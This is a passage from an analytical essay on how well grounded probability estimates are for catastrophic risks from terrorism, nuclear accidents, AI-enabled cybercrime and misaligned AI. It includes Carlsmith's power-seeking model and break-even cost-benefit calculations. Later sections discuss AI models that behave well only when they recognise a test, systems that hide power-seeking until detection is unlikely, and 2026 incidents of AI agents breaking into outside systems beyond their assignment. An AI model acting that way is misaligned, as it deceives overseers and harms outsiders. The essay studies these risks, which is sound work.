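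Supporters of estimating the probability of terrorist attacks rely on intelligence analysts, who would have to consider what terrorists know when judging how likely an attack is. These supporters accept that intelligence is limited and uncertain, but consider it one of the best sources on how terrorists think. Ezell also complained that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that he and his co-authors had already identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that he had not addressed any of their examples. They argued that if an attacker knows something the analysts don't, asking the analysts to imagine his knowledge may be worse than useless.

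Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can always state a probability for an attacker's choice. But Brown and Cox's example shows that to choose a defence, the analyst also needs to know how that choice would change with the attacker's information and with the defence itself. Giving separate probabilities of attack for different defences and for different information the attacker might have, instead of a single fixed number, would meet much of Brown and Cox's objection.

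The example also suggests that an attacker's ability to adapt affects forecasts of which plan he will choose much more than forecasts of whether he will succeed. Depending on what he can learn, the probability that he chooses plan A is 0%, 30% or 40%, while the probability that some attack succeeds ranges only from 60% to 72%. But the example assumes that he is determined to attack if he can, and the number of people who would try to cause an engineered epidemic is among the least certain inputs to an estimate of that risk.

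### The Lugar survey

While the department was preparing its first assessment, Senator Richard Lugar was asking experts directly for probabilities. Lugar chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and had helped to create the American programme for securing Soviet weapons. His office approached 132 experts, and *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports answers from 85 of them. He asked, for example, for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten.

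| Type of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. Whether that is true of chemical attacks depends on how one reads "major" and "numerous", which the question didn't define.

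The quiet decade does not show that the experts were wrong. An expert who gives a biological attack a 20% chance expects no attack four times out of five, so the absence of one favours a forecaster who said 2% over one who said 20% by only 1.2 to 1 (0.98 ÷ 0.80). In December 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, had reasoned otherwise, saying that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

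Combining the four types of attack gives a somewhat better test. If the types were independent, the ten-year medians would imply about a 33% chance that none would happen, and the averages about 20%. Neither is low enough to discredit the group. The four types also share causes, such as the strength of al-Qaeda, so a decade with none of them is more likely than these figures suggest.

The decade does count heavily against the most extreme answers. Four respondents were certain that there would be a nuclear attack within ten years, and four put the chance of a biological attack at 97% or more. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and estimated the annual chance at about a tenth of Garwin's figure. Ten years without an explosion favour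 2% a year over 20% by about 7.6 to 1.

Another question in the survey gives much better evidence about the experts' judgement. Their median estimate was that four new countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Only North Korea carried out a first nuclear test in that time, so the correct answer was at most one, but 69 of the 77 people who answered had said two or more. A count can show how far off a forecaster was, whereas a single event that didn't happen can only rule out forecasters who were nearly sure of it. The overestimate is a reason to suspect that the experts also exaggerated the risk of attacks, though it doesn't prove that they did.

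The answers had weaknesses that could be seen without waiting ten years to check them. Booker and colleagues estimate that the type of attack and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Differences between the experts presumably explain some of the rest. About 12% of all answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in the ranges on either side. Many respondents probably answered 50%, and some of them may have meant that they had no idea. The group was also unlikely to be representative. Lugar chose experts whose opinions he valued, and nearly four-fifths of them thought their governments spent too little on preventing proliferation, while none thought their governments spent too much.

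Lugar warned that the study was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but the warning was ignored in most of the documents that cited it over the next two decades. He also suggested that the combined risk of all four attacks over ten years was as high as 70%. He did not explain how he got this figure, so readers could not tell what it assumed. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce it, although treating the four medians as independent gives 67%.

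### The Reactor Safety Study

The method that the Department of Homeland Security borrowed had already come into serious doubt thirty years earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen Report, tried to calculate the probability and consequences of serious accidents at American nuclear plants. Too few such accidents had happened to estimate their probability from past frequency, so the researchers added up the probabilities of the chains of component failures that could lead to one. Before the study began, Stephen Hanauer, a government safety adviser, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

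The calculations used event trees together with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the faults that could have caused it. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a maintenance mistake, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. An analyst who misses these common-cause failures can underestimate the risk tenfold, even with perfect data on single pumps.

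Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in 1977 the commission appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that the method was sound and that the commission should use it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

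The panel blamed the narrow bands on poor data, wrong statistical methods and a failure to quantify common-cause failures. It found mistakes in both directions. For example, the study gave too little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make its estimates too high. The panel also called the report "inscrutable" because readers could not follow a calculation from beginning to end. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarized a related complaint that the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded good criticisms. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis told an interviewer it was "exactly right" that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

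Others tried to measure the error that the panel had not quantified. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. An industry source had reasons to prefer a lower risk estimate but less to gain from wider error bars.

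Frank von Hippel, a member of the panel, accepted that experience sets an upper limit on the probability of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts. But he was not convinced that the method could justify much confidence that the true probability was far below that limit. His doubt also applies to a deliberate epidemic, for which the historical record rules out only annual rates above about 6%.

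### How regulators recovered the method

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary, which the panel had found misleading. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the commission as also saying that it no longer regarded the overall numerical estimate as reliable. Staff became wary of the whole approach. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the commission's blog, the method was effectively abandoned for two months.

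In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important risks, and the accident involved both. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the commission's research and regulation didn't sufficiently reflect these findings. The study had therefore been useful for identifying important risks, even though nobody could trust its total. A single accident could not show whether that total was right.

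The panel's recommendations match this division. It advised against using the method to state the absolute risk of part of a plant unless the data were adequate and analysts could quantify the uncertainty. But it recommended the method for guiding research and inspections and for comparing designs. Where data were poor, analysts could still map the possible accidents and give upper or lower limits, "without pressure to quantify" the rest. The panel also accepted subjective probabilities from people with enough technical expertise to make them credible.

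The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later returned to numerical estimates with more care. It studied five plants to update the 1975 study, and had a special committee review the draft because its policy on severe accidents would rely on the results. Regulators can also use plant studies to judge everyday problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a broken emergency pump, whose importance depends on which other equipment could still do its job.

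These repairs were possible because reactors produce a lot of evidence about small failures. Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, engineers know how the parts fit together, and a regulator can require plants to report faults, so the data grow with each year of operation. Reading a risk assessment also doesn't make a pump more likely to fail, so one year's failure rate is usually a fair guide to the next.

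### What carries over to AI misuse

Much of what the reviewers criticized in 1978 and 2008 was poor practice unrelated to terrorists. Researchers who model AI misuse can correct their arithmetic, widen their intervals, allow for inputs that rise together, invite reviewers who don't already agree with them, and show their working. Righetti's apparent slip over presidential assassinations is easy to find because he gives the numbers behind it, whereas the Rasmussen Report was too hard for many of its reviewers to follow.

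Laboratory ability is the input that most resembles a reactor component, because cells in a dish don't respond to defences and researchers can repeat their trials. The results will go out of date as AI improves, but researchers can run the trials again with new models and different participants. An attacker, by contrast, can choose a virus, target or AI model after seeing what the defenders have done.

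This matters most when analysts estimate what a safeguard would achieve. Suppose 100 would-be attackers rely on one company's model, and a new safeguard stops 90 of them from getting useful help. If 60 of those 90 switch to an open-weight model that is just as good, the safeguard has removed 30% of the risk instead of 90%. Even an accurate estimate of the original risk could give the wrong value for the safeguard. Analysts have to estimate the switching separately, and past attacks provide little evidence about it if the alternative model is new.

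Estimating the probability of attacks is still feasible when they are frequent, even if the attackers adapt. Ransomware gangs constantly change their methods, but they attack every day, so an insurer can see the effect in its claims and adjust its estimates. Severe reactor accidents are rare, but engineers can learn about them by studying components, which don't adapt as attackers do. A deliberate epidemic is rare and also depends on someone's decision to attempt it, which better estimation methods can do little to predict.

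## Whether misuse is better grounded than misalignment

Someone who accepts the unreliability critique for estimates of extinction can still defend estimates of misuse. An analyst of misuse studies kinds of people who already exist, such as ransomware gangs and terrorist cults, and has some record of what they have tried. She can also test how much AI helps them, as Active Site did with its novices. An analyst of misalignment has to judge what future AI systems will aim for and whether people could stop them. Crime figures or a new trial may reveal a wrong input to a misuse estimate within a few years, while an error in a misalignment estimate might become clear only through the catastrophe itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in AI as Normal Technology that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

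People on opposite sides of the wider debate accept parts of the claim that misuse is better grounded than misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor rank catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to them, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements resolved the question. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold and more observation won't remove much of it. Narayanan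 and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in the same sense as the asteroid, since research might show that the assumptions behind it are false for real AI systems.

Whether a risk is speculative or certainly exists doesn't determine how far to trust its probability estimate. The asteroid risk was speculative, but its 2% came from measured positions and well-understood physics, and few probabilities have better support. The 10% for nuclear war may be little more than a guess, even though that risk certainly exists.

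Others reject the contrast between misuse and misalignment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that policymakers can set speculative risks apart and give them low priority. It predicts that AI systems will start improving themselves within two to ten years, which would also make any forecast of misuse based on today's systems obsolete. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, finds that misalignment does have reference classes. Depending on how one chooses and combines them, they give a prior probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070. This range is about 1,700-fold, not much wider than the thousandfold interval for the annual rate of deliberate epidemics, estimated from fifty years without one. But the extinction range reflects disagreement about which past cases are relevant, while the epidemic interval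 remains even after an analyst has settled on a reference class.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Misuse modellers have their best chance with cybercrime, because attacks are frequent and researchers have many tests of hacking ability. In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts to use this evidence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They included ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Each model multiplies four factors:

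Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised every factor by 50%, the expected loss would rise about fivefold. AI can therefore greatly increase that loss without transforming any one part of an attack.

The chance of success is itself a product of several probabilities. Murray and colleagues divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and extracting data. They chose the steps that mattered for each scenario and assumed that the attacker must succeed at all of them. They built the baseline from threat reports, government and police data, information from security companies, and case studies, mostly from before attackers made much use of AI. One specialist reviewed each baseline model.

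To estimate uplift, they needed to connect AI systems' test scores with crime, so they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing these systems. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. They picked five tasks from each and ranked them by difficulty. They asked, for example, how many gangs would attack small companies if attackers had an AI system that could solve the third task and all the easier ones.

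For ransomware against small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They answered alone, discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered again.

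This took so much work that the nine experts covered only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

With AI at its October 2025 capability, the estimated loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still in a hypothetical case where AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. Amateur phishing had the largest increase from 2025-level AI. No single one of the four factors drove the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

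In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimate fell below the baseline. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which probably explains part of the fall. For example, if the baseline gives a 90% chance that an average attack costs $1 million and a 10% chance that it costs $50 million, its mean is $5.9 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI doubles the likely cost, but leaves out the expensive possibility, gives a mean of $2 million, which is about two-thirds lower even though the expert thinks AI makes attacks worse. These results are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

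Only the scenario of ransomware against small companies has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of passing each step were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates, being 70% lower on two quantities would make the product about 11 times lower. Murray and colleagues report differences of more than tenfold in the estimated increase in total risk. If the same thing happened in the other eight models, their results are too low, but nobody can tell without human estimates.

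The human answers had problems too. One expert estimated an input with AI at a third of the baseline figure, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one would expect if they took disagreement seriously, but others hardly widened theirs.

The estimates also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable. In almost every scenario the distribution of possible losses widened, and the human experts gave more and more weight to extreme losses. This is reasonable, since nobody has seen attackers use an AI system that can solve every task. But the estimates are therefore least precise for the systems that would worry a regulator most.

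Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can help set priorities. Even setting priorities this way requires some care, because the test scores are least relevant to phishing, the scenario with the largest increase. Phishing depends mostly on the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark tests. A ranking of the nine scenarios would also be wrong if the simulated experts underestimated some increases more than others.

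### How far the cyber evidence reaches

One advantage of these models is that reviewers can check them against crime figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, reviewers can find the mistake. Smaller errors would be hard to notice, because losses from cybercrime fluctuate a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues intend the same method to work for biological weapons and loss of control, but have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. They also note that there is little data on harm clearly caused by AI.

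The baseline is less reliable than the number of attacks suggests. Attackers say little about their operations and usually publicize only their successes, but estimating the chance that an attacker passes a particular step requires data on failures too. Victims can't report intrusions they haven't noticed. Murray and colleagues also found that sources gave widely different values for the same statistic, and that figures more than a year old might be out of date.

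The models also leave out defenders' responses because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI sooner, though they say the models could be extended. If companies used AI to fix vulnerabilities faster, losses could rise less than the estimates imply. The researchers also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, by getting around its safeguards or modifying an open-weight model. Both choices tend to make the estimates too high.

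Estimating the risk of a new kind of attack takes much more guesswork than estimating how AI changes an existing crime, because the baseline is zero. For example, no amateur hackers are known to attack the control systems of uranium processing plants, and multiplying zero attackers or zero attempts by any uplift still gives zero. The analyst has to invent an absolute number of attacks instead. If nobody has imagined the attack, she can't even name the factors to estimate.

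The method also fails to capture rare disasters. The experts gave ranges for average damage, and Murray and colleagues doubt that people can intuitively include very unlikely, very large losses in an average. Suppose routine ransomware costs between $8 billion and $12 billion a year, and the chance of a $1 trillion attack is between 0.01% and 1% a year. The large attack adds between $0.1 billion and $10 billion to the expected annual loss. Perfect data on routine ransomware would remove $4 billion of uncertainty, but almost $10 billion would remain. We may therefore learn little about the risk of catastrophe from good data on ordinary crime.

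### Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI

The best-known stage model of misalignment, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), predates ChatGPT. Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and broke the question into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true.

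In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 80% |
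| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
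| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers, and said he gave them because the phrase "significant risk" would be harder to disagree with productively.

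In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had reconsidered. Raising premise 3 alone from 40% to 80% would have been enough. Misuse estimates are also sensitive to single judgements, but Righetti's report shows which inputs matter most, and counts limit how far some of the other inputs can move.

The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median direct estimate of the total was 1%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the medians needn't multiply exactly to the median total. It could be one if, as Carlsmith had warned, people don't fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true and so give later ones too low a probability. The same error can affect misuse models, and Righetti adjusted his figure for practical success to avoid it.

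The table also shows that the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree most about the last three premises. On the first three together, the superforecasters' figure is twice Carlsmith's, 42% against 21%. On the last three, it is about a fiftieth of his, 0.5% against 25%. The first three concern technology and incentives, and forecasters can learn something about them from current systems. The fourth and fifth concern events with no close precedent, and Carlsmith considers the sixth mostly a question of ethics. Some people might think a world under AI control could still be good, and no measurement would settle that.

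Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. He had already expected other thoughtful people to give lower numbers, the written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust superforecasters on such long-term questions.

AI researchers disagree about something even more basic, which is whether future systems will have goals of their own. Experts on ransomware may disagree about how many gangs there are, but not about whether the gangs have goals. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that regards AI as a tool people can control and another that expects it to become an agent they can't. About 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, while 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.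 Only about one in ten people responded to the survey, so these shares may not represent AI experts as a whole.

### The inputs side by side

The next table compares the inputs to the two models. "Observed" means people have recorded real cases. "Measurable now" means researchers could learn more from experiments on current systems. The last column lists what still requires judgment.

| Input | Observed | Measurable now | Judged |
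|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: attackers | Known gangs and state groups | Little | Undetected groups, and newcomers whom AI would attract |
| Cyber: attempts | Reported attacks | Little | Unreported and failed attacks |
| Cyber: success | Case studies | Performance of people with and without AI | Success against real networks whose defences improve |
| Cyber: damage | Ransom payments and recovery costs | Little | Losses larger than any on record |
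| Misalignment: capable planning systems | Abilities of current agents | Performance on tests | When systems will reach Carlsmith's threshold |
| Misalignment: incentives | Companies buying and selling agents | Whether planning ability makes systems more useful | Demand for much more capable systems |
| Misalignment: difficulty of making systems safe | Misbehaviour by current models | Behaviour in tests, and how well remedies work | Whether the remedies will work on later systems |
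| Misalignment: $1 trillion in damage | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| Misalignment: humanity loses power | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| Misalignment: loss of power is a catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

All four cyber inputs have at least some entries in the "observed" column. In the misalignment model, evidence is available for the first half of the argument but runs out in the second. Even if researchers measured the first three premises perfectly, Carlsmith and the superforecasters would still differ by a factor of fifty on the rest.

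Misalignment is also harder to estimate because it has no baseline. Gangs extorted money before AI, so when an analyst compares the risk of extortion with and without AI, some of her errors cancel. The risk of misaligned AI is zero without AI, so she can't calculate a ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it. Her estimate of misalignment has to be correct in absolute terms, as would an estimate for an entirely new kind of cyberattack.

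### Human aims and machine aims

Terrorists' intentions are much harder to measure than those of the criminals in the cyber models, most of whom want money. The rate of attempts was one of the worst-supported inputs in Righetti's model of epidemics, and attackers may change their plans once they see the defences. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI. They add that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so the cases in it depend partly on what journalists find interesting.

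In some ways, researchers can study an AI system better than they can study a terrorist. They can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail to see its effect. They can also examine its internal workings, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as an advantage for defenders. An estimate of how often an existing model disobeys instructions could therefore be better grounded than an estimate of how often biologists attempt mass murder.

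This advantage has limits. A model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they think developers can manage the problem through engineering. Carlsmith worries about systems that behave well long after release because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk of detection. Catastrophe estimates also mostly concern future models, which may differ from those researchers can test today. Human abilities and motives change less from year to year than models do, so evidence about terrorists stays useful for longer.

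### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Misalignment also has a record of real incidents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had attacked targets outside its assignment, though in a simulation. Some of the real break-ins happened partly because people had set up the tests badly. The real break-ins show that agents can take harmful, unauthorized actions outside the laboratory, but they don't show that agents seek power for themselves, because the agents were supposed to be hacking something.

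Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to catch such behaviour early, because a system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their example, a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would soon be switched off. The 2026 incidents came to light during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they had already affected outsiders, so testing was a source of risk.

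These incidents make Carlsmith's third premise somewhat more plausible, since they suggest that developers can't yet reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. They provide much less evidence about the fourth and fifth premises. titotal points out that deaths from AI are too few to establish a trend like the one for terrorism, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

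Waiting for more incidents won't solve this problem. Suppose developers report 10 unauthorized break-ins a year for two years, and none leads to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the share that would do so is at most about 15%. At 10 incidents a year, that allows up to 1.5 catastrophes a year. Now suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year. The upper bound on the share falls to 0.15%, but at 1,000 incidents a year this again allows 1.5 catastrophes a year. In general, for n incidents a year over T years:

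Upper bound on catastrophes per year = n × 3 ÷ (n × T) = 3 ÷ T

The number of incidents cancels out of the estimate, so only the number of years without a catastrophe matters, and capable agents have existed for very few years. The number of contained cyberattacks or failed attempts to make biological weapons cancels out in the same way.

Extrapolating from small incidents to large ones works only if both have the same causes, which is especially doubtful for misalignment. Carlsmith expects early failures to prompt recalls, new laws and better safety practices, so a run of small incidents could make a large one less likely. But a misaligned system that waits for a good opportunity might cause no small incidents at all. The number of small incidents may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of a large one.

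Analysts also have no agreed way to count incidents. If hundreds of copies of one model take part in a single break-in, an analyst could record one incident or hundreds. To calculate a rate, she would also need to know how many times agents ran without trouble, which companies rarely publish. Developers change their models and safeguards within months, so this year's rate may describe systems that nobody will use next year.

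### A ranking by domain and severity

Probability estimates for misuse are better grounded than those for misalignment when the harms are of similar size, but how well grounded an estimate is often depends more on the size of the harm than on which of the two causes it. The estimates rank roughly as follows, from best supported to worst supported.

1. Routine cybercrime, such as phishing and ransomware. Attacks are frequent enough to count, and losses can expose a bad forecast within a year or two. The effect of AI is still mostly a matter of judgement.
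2. Small biological attacks, and terrorist attacks slightly larger than any on record. The counts are small but real, and the analyst doesn't have to extrapolate far.
3. Unauthorized actions by AI agents that cause limited damage. Incidents have happened and researchers can repeat the conditions, but the record is short and the systems change quickly.
4. A deliberate epidemic, or a cyberattack that kills thousands. For epidemics, history gives an upper bound on the risk without AI, and trials can measure laboratory ability. For cyberattacks, there is good evidence about break-ins but very little about mass deaths. In both cases, someone has to guess how many people will try.
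5. Human extinction or permanent loss of control. For misaligned AI, the premises that matter most have no precedent and no current experiment can test them. Extinction through misuse belongs here too, because the record of ordinary attacks is almost useless at that scale.

The third and fourth places could change. A few years of consistent reporting on AI agents would strengthen the evidence for the third, and trials with newer models would improve the evidence on epidemics. For now, the evidence for limited misalignment is better than the evidence for some catastrophic misuse. Finding the ransomware figures convincing gives a regulator no reason to trust a figure for an engineered epidemic, even though both would be deliberate.

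## Which decisions survive a wide interval

A government can sometimes make a good decision with a poor estimate. If a safeguard is worth its cost at every probability in an interval, or at none of them, officials can adopt or reject it without knowing which probability is right. A better estimate could change the decision only if the safeguard is worth its cost at some probabilities in the interval but not others, so it helps to calculate the probability at which it becomes worthwhile.

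### The break-even probability

Suppose an attack has a probability p of happening each year and would cause a loss L. A measure that costs C a year and removes a share r of the risk saves r × p × L a year on average, so:

Net benefit = r × p × L − C

The measure breaks even when the net benefit is zero, which gives the break-even probability, p*:

p* = C ÷ (r × L)

Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, have used this calculation to judge counter-terrorism spending. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) compared three ways of preventing a repeat of the September 11 hijackings. Barriers that protect the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year for all US airliners, and would break even if the chance of an otherwise successful attack were 0.5% a year, or one attack every 200 years. Arming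 pilots breaks even at 2% a year. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would break even only if there were more than two such attacks every year.

An official who didn't know whether the annual chance of such a hijacking was 5% or 50% could therefore still pay for the barriers and the armed pilots, and spend less on air marshals. Stewart and Mueller suggest roughly this, including a 75% cut in spending on the marshals. Their method calculates a threshold probability, and the decision-maker judges, with expert advice, whether the real threat exceeds it.

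The method still needs figures for the loss and the share of risk removed. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) asked how many attacks would justify the $75 billion a year that the United States had added to domestic counter-terrorism spending since 2001. If the money halved the risk, it would be justified only if the country would otherwise face 300 attacks a year like the Boston Marathon bombing ($500 million each), 30 a year like the 2005 London bombings ($5 billion each), or three every four years like September 11 ($200 billion each). They found these rates implausible and concluded that the increase was probably too large.

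Mueller and Stewart's figures also include a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station in New York, with a loss of $5 trillion. That attack alone would justify the spending if its probability were 3% a year. Garwin's estimate of 20% a year for a nuclear explosion is well above that threshold, but a figure a tenth as large would be below it. Mueller and Stewart's conclusion depends on their judgement that such an attack is very unlikely.

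### Two measures against a deliberate epidemic

The same calculation works for misuse of AI. In Righetti's scenario, where AI coaches people in laboratory work and attack planning, the 90% interval for the annual probability of a deliberate epidemic runs from 0.15% to 12.75%. The average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. At $8 million a life, slightly below the $8.75 million that Righetti uses, the loss is $20 trillion, not counting illness or economic disruption.

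A hypothetical measure A, such as a system for checking who orders synthetic DNA, would cost $200 million a year and remove 20% of the risk. A hypothetical measure B, such as broad restrictions on advanced AI, would cost $100 billion a year and remove 30%.

A: p* = $200 million ÷ (20% × $20 trillion) = 0.005%

B: p* = $100 billion ÷ (30% × $20 trillion) = 1.7%

| Annual probability | 0.15% | 1.05% (median) | 12.75% |
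|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss with neither measure | $30 billion | $210 billion | $2,550 billion |
| Net benefit of A | $5.8 billion | $42 billion | $510 billion |
| Net benefit of B | −$91 billion | −$37 billion | $665 billion |

Option A is worth its cost throughout the interval, so the government should adopt it. Option B could waste $91 billion a year or save $665 billion, so the interval alone isn't enough to decide whether to adopt it. At the bottom of the interval, even a perfect safeguard wouldn't be worth $100 billion, because the whole risk costs only $30 billion a year.

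A also survives large errors in the other inputs. Suppose it removed only 5% of the risk and the average epidemic killed 400,000 people, the lowest average in the sources Righetti compares. Its break-even probability would rise to 0.125%, which is still below the interval. Someone who distrusts the whole model can't be sure the annual risk is above 0.15%, since fifty years without a deliberate epidemic are compatible with much lower rates. But to reject A as originally described, they would have to believe the annual risk is below 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

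B is more sensitive to the value placed on a life. Mueller and Stewart put the common figure at $6–7 million and mention a study for the Department of Homeland Security that would double it for deaths from terrorism. B breaks even at about 2.1% with the common figure and 1.0% with the doubled one.

The break-even points also depend on whose deaths a government counts. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if deaths were spread evenly and the American government counted only its own citizens, the loss would be about $0.8 trillion. A would then break even at 0.125%, just below the interval, but B would break even at 42%, far above it. A country paying for B alone could therefore justify it only by counting deaths abroad, though several countries could share the cost.

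Righetti thinks the risk in his scenario "demands action, but not overreaction". He suggests filtering dangerous material out of training data, blocking harmful requests and controlling access to the most capable models. He compares this to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. The break-even figures also support preferring cheap, targeted measures, although they don't rule out B.

### Matching the probability to the event

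A break-even probability applies only to the event whose loss was used to calculate it. A's break-even probability of 0.005% assumes 2.5 million deaths. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, but they were for an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. That range therefore doesn't show that A is worth its cost, even though none of it falls below 0.005%.

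If the outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, the loss would be $0.8 trillion:

A: p* = $200 million ÷ (20% × $0.8 trillion) = 0.125%

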